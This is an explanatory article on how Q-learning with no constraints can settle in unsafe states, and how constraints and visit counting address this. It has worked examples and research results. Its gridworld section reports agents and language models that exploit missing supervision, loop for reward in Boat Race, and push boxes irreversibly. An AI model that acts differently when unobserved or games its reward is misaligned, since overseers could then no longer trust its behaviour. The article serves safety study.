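# Why Q-learning without constraints can settle in unsafe states, and how constraints change the states it visits

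## What Q-learning maximises and how visits to states are counted

Q-learning is an algorithm from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Christopher Watkins introduced it in his 1989 doctoral thesis at Cambridge. The algorithm's only objective is to maximise expected reward, with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones. A designer usually also cares where the agent spends its time while earning that reward. If the states with the highest rewards are unsafe and the reward does not reflect the danger, an agent that has learned its task perfectly can spend most of its time in them. The subfield of safe reinforcement learning deals with this problem, most often by setting a limit on unsafe behaviour alongside the reward.

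### States, actions and rewards

Researchers describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP). For example, a driver on a long motorway might decide once a minute whether to speed up or slow down. The *states* are the situations the car can be in, which are within the speed limit, over the limit, or crashed. The *actions* are speeding up and slowing down. The *transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. Speeding up puts the car over the limit for the next minute and slowing down brings it back within the limit, but any minute over the limit carries a small chance of a crash. The *reward* is the distance covered in that minute, say 1.5 km within the limit and 2 km over it.

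The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much delayed rewards count. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a kilometre driven ten minutes from now counts about 0.35 times as much as one driven now. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always slow down" and "toss a coin every minute" are both policies.

### The update

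Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, define the Q-value of an action in a state as the expected discounted reward from taking that action there and following a given policy afterwards. An agent that knew the Q-values of the best possible policy would have an easy job, since it would only have to pick the action with the highest number in each state. Q-learning estimates those numbers without knowing the transition probabilities. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each state and action, and after each step it changes one entry:

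Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) ]

Here s is the state the agent was in, a the action it took, r the reward it received and s′ the state it landed in. The term max_b Q(s′, b) is the highest current estimate among the actions b available in s′, which is the agent's best guess at the value of being in s′. The bracket is a new estimate of Q(s, a) based on one step of experience. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old entry moves towards this new estimate.

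Suppose the table holds 10 for speeding up while within the limit, and the best entry for the state over the limit is 15. The driver speeds up, covers 1.5 km in that minute and ends up over the limit. With γ = 0.9 the bracket comes to 1.5 + 0.9 × 15 = 15, and with α = 0.2 the entry moves from 10 to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 15 = 11. The high value of the state over the limit has raised the value of the decision that leads to it. Over many updates, it also raises the values of earlier decisions. The only new information each update uses is the distance covered and the state the car ends up in.

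### When the estimates converge

Watkins and Dayan proved that the table converges with probability 1 to the optimal Q-values, on the following conditions. The task has finitely many states and actions, and the rewards are bounded. The agent stores its estimates in a look-up table, as above. It tries every action in every state infinitely often. Finally, the step sizes α₁, α₂, … that it uses on successive tries of any one state-action pair satisfy

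Σ αᵢ = ∞ and Σ αᵢ² < ∞

A step size of 1/(n + 1) on the nth try satisfies both conditions. The step sizes sum to infinity, so experience can outweigh the starting entries, however wrong they were. The squares of the step sizes have a finite sum, so the random noise dies out. A constant step size is common in practice, but its squares sum to infinity, so the estimates keep fluctuating wherever rewards or transitions are random.

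Watkins and Dayan's proof uses an imaginary card game. Each card records one experience (state, action, next state, reward, step size), and the newest card is on top. The bottom card holds the starting entries of the agent's table. To play an action in a state, the player deals from the top until a card matches both, then tosses a biased coin whose chance of heads is that card's step size. On heads, the player collects the card's reward, moves to its next state and continues with the cards underneath. On tails, the player keeps searching down the deck. A player who reaches the bottom card collects the starting entry for that state and action, and the game ends. Watkins and Dayan showed that the agent's table holds exactly the optimal Q-values of this game, and that the game's rewards and transition probabilities approach those of the real task as the deck grows. The table therefore approaches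 the optimal Q-values of the real task.

Regehr and Ayoub (2021), in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*, rebuild this argument using only one outside theorem. They stress that how the agent picks its actions does not matter for convergence, as long as it covers all state-action pairs well enough.

None of this is reassuring about safety. The limit depends on the rewards, the transitions and γ, so longer training brings the agent closer to whatever the reward favours, dangerous or not. And "every action in every state" includes the dangerous ones. Watkins and Dayan remark that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under weaker conditions in a random environment. (They also remark that the experiences need not form one continuous sequence, which leaves room for collecting some of them in a simulator instead of a real car.)

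The guarantee also applies only when Q-learning uses a look-up table. Watkins had already shown in his thesis that the method may not converge correctly without one. The deep Q-network, the variant that reached superhuman scores on Atari video games, replaces the table with a neural network, so the theorem does not cover it.

### The policy that acts and the policy the agent learns

To try every action, the agent must sometimes take actions that don't have the highest entry in its table. A common method is ε-greedy, in which the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest entry. The rule the agent follows to generate data is the *behaviour policy*. The *greedy policy* always takes the action with the highest entry, and designers normally deploy it after training.

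Q-learning chooses actions with a behaviour policy but learns about the greedy policy, because the max in its update values the next state as if the agent will take its best action there, whatever it actually does. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, calls such methods off-policy, unlike on-policy methods, which evaluate and improve the same policy that generates the data.

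This difference affects how often each state is visited. If ε is 0.1 in the motorway example, ignoring crashes, the driver picks at random in 10% of minutes. Half of those picks match the greedy action, because there are only two actions, so the driver departs from the greedy policy in 5% of minutes. If the greedy policy is always to slow down, the car will be over the limit about 5% of the time in training but never when the greedy policy is deployed. If the greedy policy is always to speed up, the car will be over the limit about 95% of the time in training and 100% of the time when deployed. A count of unsafe visits is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which policy produced it.

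### Two ways of counting visits

The *discounted visitation* of a state s is

d(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

where P(sₜ = s) is the probability that the agent is in s at step t and the sum runs over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, use exactly this form. Each visit counts with the same weight γᵗ that the agent's objective gives to a reward at that moment. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), and the factor in front rescales them so that the shares of all the states sum to one.

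The *long-run visit share* does not use discounting. Singh, Gupta and Shroff (2020), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, define it as the expected number of steps spent in a state divided by the total number of steps T, as T grows without bound. They count state-action pairs, which gives the same result once summed over actions. Tasks that end need an extra convention because each run is finite. *Average-DICE* (2025) gives the usual one, which treats the agent as restarting from its initial state whenever a run ends, even if no restart happens in reality.

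Now let the car make a trip of three minutes, one within the limit and then two over it, and let every later trip follow the same pattern. The long-run shares are plainly 1/3 and 2/3. For the discounted ones with γ = 0.9, the three minutes of a trip carry weights in the proportion 1 : 0.9 : 0.81, which add up to 2.71. The share within the limit is 1/2.71, or 36.9%, and the share over it is 1.71/2.71, or 63.1%. Later trips repeat the same proportions at lower weight, so they leave the shares unchanged. Other discount factors give other answers for the same driving:

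| Weighting | Within the limit | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted, γ = 0.5 | 57.1% | 42.9% |
| Discounted, γ = 0.9 | 36.9% | 63.1% |
| Discounted, γ = 0.99 | 33.7% | 66.3% |
| Long-run | 33.3% | 66.7% |

At γ = 0.5 the car appears to stay within the limit most of the time, though it is over the limit for two minutes in every three. The discounted share also depends on the order of the minutes. If the two fast minutes come first, the discounted share over the limit at γ = 0.9 rises to 70.1%, while the long-run share does not change. If the car stayed within the limit for only the first minute and exceeded it from then on, the discounted share over the limit would be 90% and the long-run share 100%.

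So the two counts differ when the early steps differ from the long-run pattern and discounting is heavy enough for those early steps to dominate. According to *When Do Off-Policy and On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Align?* (2024), discounted visitation and the long-run distribution have no direct connection in general. Their overlap depends on how quickly the process settles compared with the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. The two counts are identical if the starting state is drawn at random in proportion to the long-run shares, a fact that *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) uses for the optimal policy.

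Q-learning maximises discounted reward, so discounted visitation is the natural count for explaining what it learns. But someone who lives beside the motorway is affected by the long-run share of time the system spends in each state.

### Cost and the constrained problem

An *unsafe state* is one that the designer has marked as a state to avoid or limit. The designer tracks time in these states with a second signal, the *cost*, which in the simplest case is 1 for each step in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. On the motorway, the reward is in kilometres and the cost is in minutes over the limit. Because the two are kept separate, the designer can choose how much speeding to allow without first deciding how many kilometres a minute of speeding is worth.

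An MDP with such a limit is a *constrained MDP* (CMDP), a framework that Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. Among all policies π, it asks for the one that solves

maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ] subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ cₜ ] ≤ b

where rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, E is the expected value under π, and b is the *budget*. There can be several costs, each with its own budget. Singh and colleagues work with a version in which the limit applies to the average cost per step in the long run; with a cost of 0 or 1, that caps the long-run visit share.

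The budget b limits the discounted total on the left, which, for a cost of 0 or 1, equals the discounted visitation of the unsafe states divided by 1 − γ. A designer who will accept 20% of discounted time over the limit, with γ = 0.9, must therefore set b = 2, not 0.2. Kushwaha and colleagues include the factor 1 − γ in their definition of visitation but omit the division by 1 − γ when they equate the discounted total with the visitation-weighted sum. This doesn't matter for the reward, because rescaling it does not change which policy is best, but it makes a budget wrong by a factor of ten at γ = 0.9.

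### Unsafe states that end the run and unsafe states that last

The motorway has two states that a designer might mark as unsafe. A crash is *terminal* because it ends the trip, while driving over the limit is *persistent* because the car can stay in that state.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues study the terminal kind, in simulated robots where a failure ends the episode (one run of the task). The cost of an episode is then either 0 or 1, and its undiscounted expected value is simply the probability of failure. Such a state can be catastrophic, but it cannot take up much time. Even if every trip ended in a crash after 20 minutes of driving, the crashed state would account for one step in 21. (This relies on the restart convention. A model that leaves the car in the crashed state for ever would give it a long-run share of 100% after a single accident, which reflects the bookkeeping more than the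 driving.)

Terminal and persistent unsafe states also affect the agent's reward differently. Nothing follows a crash, so the future term in the Q-learning update is zero there, and the agent loses the reward for the kilometres it would still have covered. An agent with positive rewards therefore has some incentive to avoid terminal states, even when nothing marks them as unsafe. If each step carries a negative reward, the incentive reverses, because ending early avoids further negative rewards. A persistent unsafe state keeps giving reward for as long as the agent remains in it, so no such loss of future reward pushes the agent out.

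Singh and colleagues give a simple example of the persistent kind. One state gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 per step, and the other gives neither. From the costly state, the process stays or leaves with equal probability whatever the agent does. From the free state, the better action leads to the costly state with probability θ > 1/2. The policy with the highest reward always takes that action, so in the long run it spends a share 2θ/(1 + 2θ) of its steps in the costly state, or 64% at θ = 0.9. Singh and colleagues use the example to show that UCRL2, a standard learning algorithm built for reward alone, settles on this policy and breaks any cost limit below that share.

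## Predicting where a reward-only policy will go

In Singh and colleagues' example, the rewards and transition probabilities were enough to work out that the highest-reward policy spends 64% of its time in the costly state. A designer can make the same kind of forecast before training for any small task whose transition probabilities are available. The forecast is for the *reward-only policy*, which maximises discounted reward with no cost, penalty or constraint. Q-learning converges to this policy, so the forecast also applies to the trained agent.

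### Return as an average over visits

Discounted visitation can count state-action pairs as well as states:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The *normalised return* is the expected discounted reward multiplied by 1 − γ. It is an average reward per step in which early steps carry more weight. A blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), shows in a few lines that it depends on the policy only through these visits:

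(1 − γ) E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

= (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ Σₐ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) r(s, a)

= Σₛ Σₐ d(s, a) r(s, a)

In the second line, the expected reward at each step is an average over state-action pairs. In the last line, the sum over time is inside the sum over state-action pairs, and the factor multiplying r(s, a) is d(s, a) by definition. For the repeating three-minute motorway trip at γ = 0.9, the car spends 36.9% of its discounted time within the limit, at 1.5 km a minute, and 63.1% over it, at 2 km a minute. The normalised return is therefore 0.369 × 1.5 + 0.631 × 2, or 1.82 km a minute.

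The formula contains no cost term, and an agent that maximises return never computes one. If the designer moved the "unsafe" label from one state to another, the reward-only policy and its visits would not change. The return rises only when visits move from state-action pairs with lower reward to pairs with higher reward, regardless of their costs.

The agent cannot move visits around freely, because it has to get to a state before it can spend time there. Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, write this as a balance that holds for every state s′:

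Σₐ d(s′, a) = (1 − γ) d₀(s′) + γ Σₛ Σₐ P(s′ | s, a) d(s, a)

Here d₀(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. The left side is the total visitation of s′, and the right side adds the runs that start there to the arrivals from all states, including s′ itself. Finding the reward-only policy means finding the visits that satisfy this balance and have the highest average reward.

### The two-state problem

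A problem with only two states is small enough to solve by hand. The safe state S pays a reward of 1 for each step the agent spends there, and the unsafe state U pays 2. The cost is 0 in S and 1 in U. The agent has two actions, which work the same way from either state. The action "safe" leads to U with probability 0.1 and to S otherwise, while "risky" leads to U with probability 0.9 and to S otherwise. The discount factor is 0.9 and the agent starts in S. (This is roughly the motorway without crashes and with less reliable pedals.)

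Let q be the discounted share of steps on which the agent takes the risky action. The balance for U is then

d(U) = 0.9 × [ 0.1 (1 − q) + 0.9 q ] = 0.09 + 0.72 q

No policy can bring the discounted visits to U below 9% or push them above 81%. The normalised return is 1 × (1 − d(U)) + 2 × d(U) = 1 + d(U), so in this problem the policy with the highest return also has the most unsafe visits.

Q-learning gets to the same answer through Q-values. Write V(s) for the highest optimal Q-value in state s. Both states offer the same actions with the same consequences, so V(U) = V(S) + 1. If risky is the better action,

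V(S) = 1 + 0.9 × [ 0.1 V(S) + 0.9 (V(S) + 1) ] = 1.81 + 0.9 V(S)

which gives V(S) = 18.10. This is Q*(S, risky), where the star marks the Q-values of the best policy. The other action is worth

Q*(S, safe) = 1 + 0.9 × [ 0.9 × 18.10 + 0.1 × 19.10 ] = 17.38

so risky is indeed better. In U both numbers are higher by 1, and risky wins there too. The reward-only policy takes the risky action at every step. Only four policies take a fixed action in each state:

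| Policy | Discounted visits to U | Long-run visits to U | Discounted reward from S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 9% | 10% | 10.90 |
| Safe in S, risky in U | 32.1% | 50% | 13.21 |
| Risky in S, safe in U | 47.1% | 50% | 14.71 |
| Always risky | 81% | 90% | 18.10 |

The discounted figure for the always-risky policy is lower than the long-run one because the agent always starts in S, and the first step carries 10% of the weight. U accounts for 90% of the remaining 90%, or 81% of the total.

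### Why a 4% gap moves most of the visits

The Q-values in S are 18.10 for the risky action and 17.38 for the safe one, a difference of 0.72, or 4%. The greedy policy uses only the order of the two values, so even with this small difference it always takes the risky action and spends 81% of its discounted time in U. An agent that chose each action in proportion to its Q-value would take the risky one 51% of the time and spend about 46% of its discounted time in U.

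A much smaller gap would give the same result. If the reward in U were 1.01 instead of 2, the two Q-values in S would differ by 0.0072, less than a tenth of a percent, and the reward-only policy would still spend 81% of its discounted time in U. If the reward were 0.99, that share would drop to 9%. No share in between is stable, because the normalised return is linear in d(U), and a line that is not flat has its maximum at one end.

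The 4% is the loss from a single safe action, because Q*(S, safe) is the value of taking the safe action once and the best action, which is risky, at every later step. The agent makes the same comparison at each step, with the same result. An agent that always takes the safe action gives up 0.72 at every step, for a discounted total of 0.72/(1 − 0.9) = 7.2, which is the difference between 18.10 and 10.90 and about 40% of the best return.

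A longer horizon makes the percentage look more reassuring and the visits worse:

| γ | Q*(S, risky) | Q*(S, safe) | Gap | Discounted visits to U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.90 | 2.50 | 13.8% | 45% |
| 0.9 | 18.10 | 17.38 | 4.0% | 81% |
| 0.99 | 189.10 | 188.31 | 0.4% | 89% |

The absolute gap barely changes between the last two rows, but the value of everything that happens later grows tenfold, so the gap looks much smaller by comparison. A small gap matters during training, when errors in the Q-table can exceed it and the greedy action may flip back and forth. Once the Q-table has converged, those errors are gone and the agent takes the risky action every time.

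Small changes in behaviour can greatly change how often an agent visits a state, even without a maximum. The policy in the second row of the earlier table differs from always-safe only in U, where the always-safe agent spends 9% of its discounted time. Changing the action in U more than triples the visits to it, because the agent tends to stay once it arrives. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found a similar effect in a simulator of diabetes patients. A controller whose reward included the price of insulin gave only slightly smaller doses than a normal controller, yet the patient's typical glucose level was far outside the healthy range.

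### Short routes through unsafe states

In the two-state problem, the unsafe state gives a higher reward than the safe one. A designer who checks only for unsafe states with higher rewards will miss those that give no reward but lie on the way to a state that does.

Suppose a goal is worth 10 and nothing else carries any reward. A short route reaches the goal on step 4 after passing through three unsafe cells on steps 1 to 3. A longer route reaches it on step 10 and is safe throughout. With γ = 0.9 and full weight on the first step, the values are

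short route: 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29

long route: 10 × 0.9⁹ = 3.87

The agent takes the short route, and three of the four cells it enters are unsafe. It takes this route because arriving six steps earlier nearly doubles the discounted visitation of the goal. Only the goal gives a reward, so the return is proportional to that visitation.

A large enough penalty for each unsafe cell would reverse the choice. At γ = 0.9, the three cells have discount weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.81, which add up to 2.71, so the penalty has to exceed (7.29 − 3.87)/2.71, or about 1.26. At γ = 0.99, the two routes are worth 9.70 and 9.14, and a penalty of about 0.19 is enough. A designer who tuned the penalty at 0.99 and later trained with 0.9, perhaps to speed up learning, would send the agent back through the unsafe cells without changing the reward. Lowering γ does not always raise the required penalty, however. At γ =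 0.5, it falls to 0.70 because the goal is so heavily discounted that even the short route is worth only 1.25.

With no discounting, both routes are worth 10 and the agent has no reason to prefer either. Many designers then add a reward of −1 per step to discourage delay, which makes the agent prefer the short route again. The long route now returns six points less, so the penalty for each unsafe cell has to exceed 2 for the agent to choose the long route.

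### When the effect does not arise

The same calculations identify tasks in which a reward-only policy stays mostly out of unsafe states. The simplest are those in which safe states give the higher reward. If S gave a reward of 2 and U gave 1, the best policy would always take the safe action and spend 9% of discounted time in U. Likewise, if the safe route to the goal were also the shorter one, discounting would favour it.

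Unsafe states that end the run can also deter the agent, as a crash does on the motorway. Suppose U still gives a reward of 2 but then ends the run. Always taking the risky action now earns 2.88 on average, while always taking the safe one earns 6.21, so the reward-only policy switches to the safe action. But if U's final reward exceeds 10, which is what an agent could earn by staying in S forever at 1 per step, the policy chooses the risky action again.

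The effect also disappears when the reward already includes a large enough penalty for the harm. A penalty of 0.9 for each step in U would be too small, because the reward there would still be 1.1 and the agent would still spend 81% of its discounted time in U.

### What happened in the AI Safety Gridworlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small test environments that show several of these effects in trained agents. Each is a grid of at most 10 × 10 cells on which the agent moves up, down, left or right for at most 100 steps. The agent loses a point for most steps and usually earns 50 for reaching the goal cell, if there is one. Every environment also has a performance function, hidden from the agent, which DeepMind (2017) described as measuring what the designers want. The paper calls an environment a *specification problem* if the reward and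 the performance function differ, and a *robustness problem* if they are identical and the difficulty lies elsewhere.

Two agents, Rainbow and A2C, trained for a million steps in each environment. Rainbow extends the deep Q-network, and A2C is an on-policy method that adjusts its policy directly. After some tuning, both learned to collect a lot of visible reward, but they did badly on hidden performance in four of the five specification environments.

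One of these, Absent Supervisor, closely resembles the two-route example. The short path to the goal crosses a tile that carries a punishment of 30 only when a supervisor is present. The supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can observe whether it is there. The hidden function subtracts 30 for crossing the tile in every episode. Both agents took the short path when the supervisor was absent. In another environment, the agent reaches the goal fastest by pushing a box into a corner, from which it can never retrieve the box. Both agents did this, although only the hidden function penalises it.

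Boat Race went wrong in a slightly different way. The agent earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, and the designers want it to sail laps. Stepping back and forth over a single arrow tile earns exactly as much visible reward as sailing laps, although the pattern of visits is very different. Both agents settled on stepping back and forth, which makes no progress around the course.

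Island Navigation shows that a separate safety signal does little by itself. The agent has to reach a goal without stepping into water, and at every step it receives its distance from the nearest water. Both agents solved the task, but only after entering the water more than 100 times in training. Neither algorithm has a mechanism for using a side constraint, so neither used the distance signal.

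The forecast from Q-values can also fail, because it assumes that the agent will keep acting greedily. In the whisky environment, drinking from a flask gives the agent 5 points but makes 90% of its later moves exploratory, so it has trouble reaching the goal. Rainbow drank the whisky. The max in its update gives the state after drinking the value it would have if the agent could still walk straight to the goal. When Leike and colleagues replaced this update with that of Sarsa, an on-policy method, the agent learned to avoid the whisky.

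Leike and colleagues used tiny grids and discarded the worst quarter of their training runs, so the results are weak evidence of how often such failures occur in larger systems. But the results do show that agents trained on the visible reward alone will take a shortcut that reward does not penalize.

Later work on side effects tried to add a general safety term to the reward so that designers would not have to list every hazard. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) penalises the agent for making states harder to reach than they would have been under a baseline such as doing nothing. This improves on checking only whether the agent can return to its starting state, a test that treats one broken vase the same as a hundred. Another method, attainable utility preservation, has the agent keep its ability to earn other, randomly generated rewards. According to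 *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), this method avoided side effects in small gridworlds, and a single learned extra reward was enough to discourage them in more complex environments.

Laidlaw and colleagues reused the tomato-watering gridworld, in which the agent can earn visible reward by standing in a spot from which every plant looks watered. An agent trained on that reward alone scored a median of 2.35 on the true objective, while an ordinary baseline policy scored 5.86. When they penalised the agent for departing from the baseline's pattern of state visits, the score rose to 9.07.

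Çağatan and Zhao (*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, 2026) turned the gridworlds into text and gave them to language models without explaining the aim of each task. In Absent Supervisor, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 points of visible reward and 13.4 of hidden performance. The 14.7-point difference is about what one would expect if the model crossed the tile whenever the supervisor was absent, because it would escape a 30-point punishment in half its episodes.

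Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. Their training method compares whole attempts and learns no Q-values. Before training, the models scored near the floor on both visible reward and hidden performance. After training in Boat Race, models of the two largest sizes reached a visible reward of about 22 by stepping back and forth, with hidden performance near 0. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to poor exploration, because the models found a rewarding loop at once and never tried a lap. But Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model that sailed laps without this training, earned a visible reward of only 24, with a hidden performance of 48. If the episodes were equally long, switching to laps would have raised the smaller models' visible reward by only about 2, so training on that reward would barely have favored laps.

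The Island Navigation results show why it is risky to rely on terminal states as a deterrent. Most of the trained models headed for the water. Each step subtracted a point, so drowning quickly scored better than wandering for a whole episode. Reaching the goal would have scored much higher, at around 45, and one of the 14-billion-parameter runs did reach it. The others had learned a policy that was unsafe and scored poorly.

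### Whether this is just a badly written reward

The agents in all these cases are working correctly. Leike and colleagues say that the poor performance was not the fault of the agents or their settings. In the two-state problem, an agent that spent less than 81% of its discounted time in U would be failing at the task it was given. Better optimisation cannot help, since the optimiser already returns the correct answer. The designer has to find some way to state the missing requirement.

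If designers know how much reward a harm should offset, they can subtract that amount from the reward and need no constraint. Often, though, nobody can tell that the reward is bad until an agent has optimised it. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that designers choose a reward because it tracks what they want under ordinary behaviour. In one of their traffic simulations, average speed tracks commuting time well as long as the cars drive roughly like people. An agent trained to maximise average speed had its cars block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway moved freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever stop for good on an on-ramp, so ordinary traffic data would not have shown that the reward was wrong there. An agent that seeks high reward can therefore end up in states where nobody has checked the reward.

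Further training on the same reward won't reveal the mistake either, because a faulty reward gives the agent no incentive to correct it. Leike and colleagues contrast this with robustness problems, where an agent that handles the problem better also gets more reward.

A single reward may not be able to express every requirement. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of one reward signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to specify exactly what conditions a goal must meet for this to be true. The two-state problem shows why a limit on visits is a hard case for the hypothesis. Suppose the designer will accept at most 20% of discounted time in U. The best policy within that limit spends exactly 20% there and has a normalised return of 1.20. Of the four fixed policies, only always-safe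 respects the limit, and its return is 1.09, so the agent has to randomise to reach 1.20.

But for any reward defined on the states and actions, at least one of the four fixed policies is optimal. A reward can at best make the randomised policy tie with a fixed one, so an agent that maximises it may still break the limit or earn less return than it could have. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* uses this argument to show that constrained problems do not in general reduce to ordinary MDPs with the same states and actions. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) reaches the same conclusion for a wider class of goals that depend on the distribution of visits. Neither result rules out a reward defined on a larger set of states, such as one that includes a running count of past visits to U.

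Laidlaw and colleagues doubt that constraints make the designer's job any easier, because they think a constraint moves the difficulty from writing the reward to writing the constraint. The designer no longer has to decide how large a penalty the harm should carry, but must still decide which states to mark as unsafe. A designer who did not foresee that a robot could make every tomato look watered by putting a bucket over its head would not have marked that state as unsafe.

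## Measuring the visits of a trained policy

The 81% forecast for the two-state problem used exact transition probabilities. These are unknown in most real tasks, so the designer has to run the trained policy and count how often it visits each state. Counting is useful even when a forecast exists, because training may have stopped before the Q-values converged, and the trained policy may then differ from the one the forecast assumed.

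### Running the policy and counting

The designer should define the set of unsafe states before looking at any results. Otherwise, the designer may be tempted to adjust the definition to suit the results, for example by no longer counting 5 km/h over the limit as speeding. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) follows the common practice of identifying unsafe states by the end of an episode or by the cost signal. Logging the cost signal at every transition is safest, because in some gridworlds an agent that falls off a cliff reappears at the start on the next step, so a log of its positions does not show the fall.

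Next, the designer freezes the policy so that the visit count covers only one policy. The Q-table no longer changes, and the agent breaks ties between actions the same way every time.

Then the designer decides whether exploration stays on. As on the motorway, exploration changes the count: with ε = 0.1, the always-risky agent in the two-state problem spends 86% of its long-run time in U instead of 90%. The count should use whatever setting the deployed agent will have, which normally means no exploration. (A policy that randomises on purpose, for example to spend exactly 20% of its time in U, must keep its randomness, because that is part of the policy.)

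The test runs, or *roll-outs*, should begin where the deployed agent will begin. Designers often start training episodes in varied or convenient states to speed up learning, but the starting state can change the discounted share a lot. The policy that is safe in S and risky in U has a discounted share of 32.1% in U if it starts in S, but 67.9% if it starts in U.

The designer can then count the visits to unsafe states. The long-run share is the number of unsafe steps divided by the number of all steps, after dropping the early steps if the start is untypical. For the discounted share, the designer adds up the discounted unsafe visits in each roll-out, multiplies by 1 − γ and averages over roll-outs. These roll-outs need to be longer when γ is closer to 1. Stopping after 100 steps leaves out 0.003% of the weight at γ = 0.9 but 37% at γ = 0.99.

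### Three numbers to report

A useful report gives the unsafe share per step, the share of episodes with any unsafe visit, and the longest unsafe stay. The four fixed policies of the two-state problem show why one number is not enough. The episodes in this table last 20 steps and start in S:

| Policy | Long-run share of steps in U | Episodes with any visit to U | Typical longest stay in U over 10,000 steps |
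|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 10% | 86% | 4 steps |
| Safe in S, risky in U | 50% | 86% | 65 steps |
| Risky in S, safe in U | 50% | over 99% | 4 steps |
| Always risky | 90% | over 99% | 70 steps |

The two middle policies spend the same share of their time in U, but one usually leaves after a single step, while the other stays for ten steps on average and occasionally for dozens. If U stands for an overheating motor, the short visits may do no damage, while the long ones may burn the motor out. The share of episodes is the same for the first two policies, even though one spends five times as long in U as the other.

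The longest stay tends to grow with the length of the test, because more steps give more chances for an unusually long one. Longest stays are comparable only between policies tested for the same number of steps.

*A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows that if a policy keeps the expected number of unsafe visits within a limit, its probability of ever entering the unsafe region is within the same limit. Each episode with an unsafe visit adds at least 1 to the total, so if a policy averages 0.01 unsafe steps per episode, at most 1% of episodes contain one. For the always-safe policy, the average over 20 steps is 1.9, so the bound gives no information.

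### Solving for the visits exactly

When the transition probabilities are available and the state space is small, the designer can calculate the discounted shares without any roll-outs. The equation is

d = (1 − γ) μ + γ P_πᵀ d

Here d lists each state's discounted share, and μ is the start distribution. P_π is the table of transition probabilities under the policy, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state, and ᵀ swaps its rows and columns. The equation is the balance of visits from the previous section, with the policy's action probabilities built in. As *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out for the state-action version, the balance is linear in the visits, so standard linear methods can solve it.

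For the always-risky policy, both rows of P_π are (0.1, 0.9), because the risky action has the same effect from either state. The agent starts in S, so μ = (1, 0). At γ = 0.9 the two equations are

d(S) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × [ 0.1 d(S) + 0.1 d(U) ]

d(U) = 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × [ 0.9 d(S) + 0.9 d(U) ]

The shares add up to 1, so the first gives 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 and the second gives 0.81, which matches the forecast.

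The two-state problem is also a good test for a program that computes visit shares on larger tasks. A common mistake is forgetting to swap the rows and columns. The program then returns 0.19 and 0.09, which add up to 0.28, so checking that the shares sum to 1 catches the mistake. A program that counts visits in roll-outs should also return about 0.81 here before anyone relies on it for other tasks.

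Rawat writes the solution in closed form using a matrix inverse and applies it to a machine that is either good or worn. When the machine starts out good, the best policy gives the good state a discounted share of 68.97% and a long-run share of 66.67%. Setting γ to 1 removes the start distribution from the same equation. Requiring the shares to sum to 1 then gives the long-run shares, as long as the long-run behaviour does not depend on where the agent starts.

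When a task has too many states to solve for d directly, a program can start from any guess that sums to 1 and repeatedly replace d with the right-hand side. Each pass shrinks the total error to at most γ times its previous size. If the designer estimated the transition probabilities from data, errors in those estimates carry over to the shares, even when the solution looks precise.

### How large the sampling error is

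A count from roll-outs varies from one test to the next. If the true unsafe share is p and the n steps are independent, the standard error of the measured share is

√( p (1 − p) / n )

With p = 0.9 and n = 10,000, the standard error is 0.003, so about 95% of such tests would give a share between 0.894 and 0.906. The formula is right for the long-run share of the always-risky policy because that policy has a 90% chance of being in U on the next step wherever it is now, which makes each step independent of the last.

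In most tasks, an agent that is in an unsafe state now is likely to be there on the next step too, and each further step adds little information. For a process with two states, the correction is exact enough to write down. Let ρ be the chance of being in U next when the agent is in U now, minus the same chance when it is in S now. For long runs the standard error becomes

√( p (1 − p) / n × (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ) )

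For the policy that is safe in S and risky in U, ρ = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the last factor is 9. Its long-run share is 50%, so for 10,000 steps the simple formula gives an error of 0.005, but the correct error is 0.015. Those steps give the same precision as about 1,100 independent ones. The policy that is risky in S and safe in U has ρ = −0.8 because it keeps switching between the states, and its error is only 0.0017.

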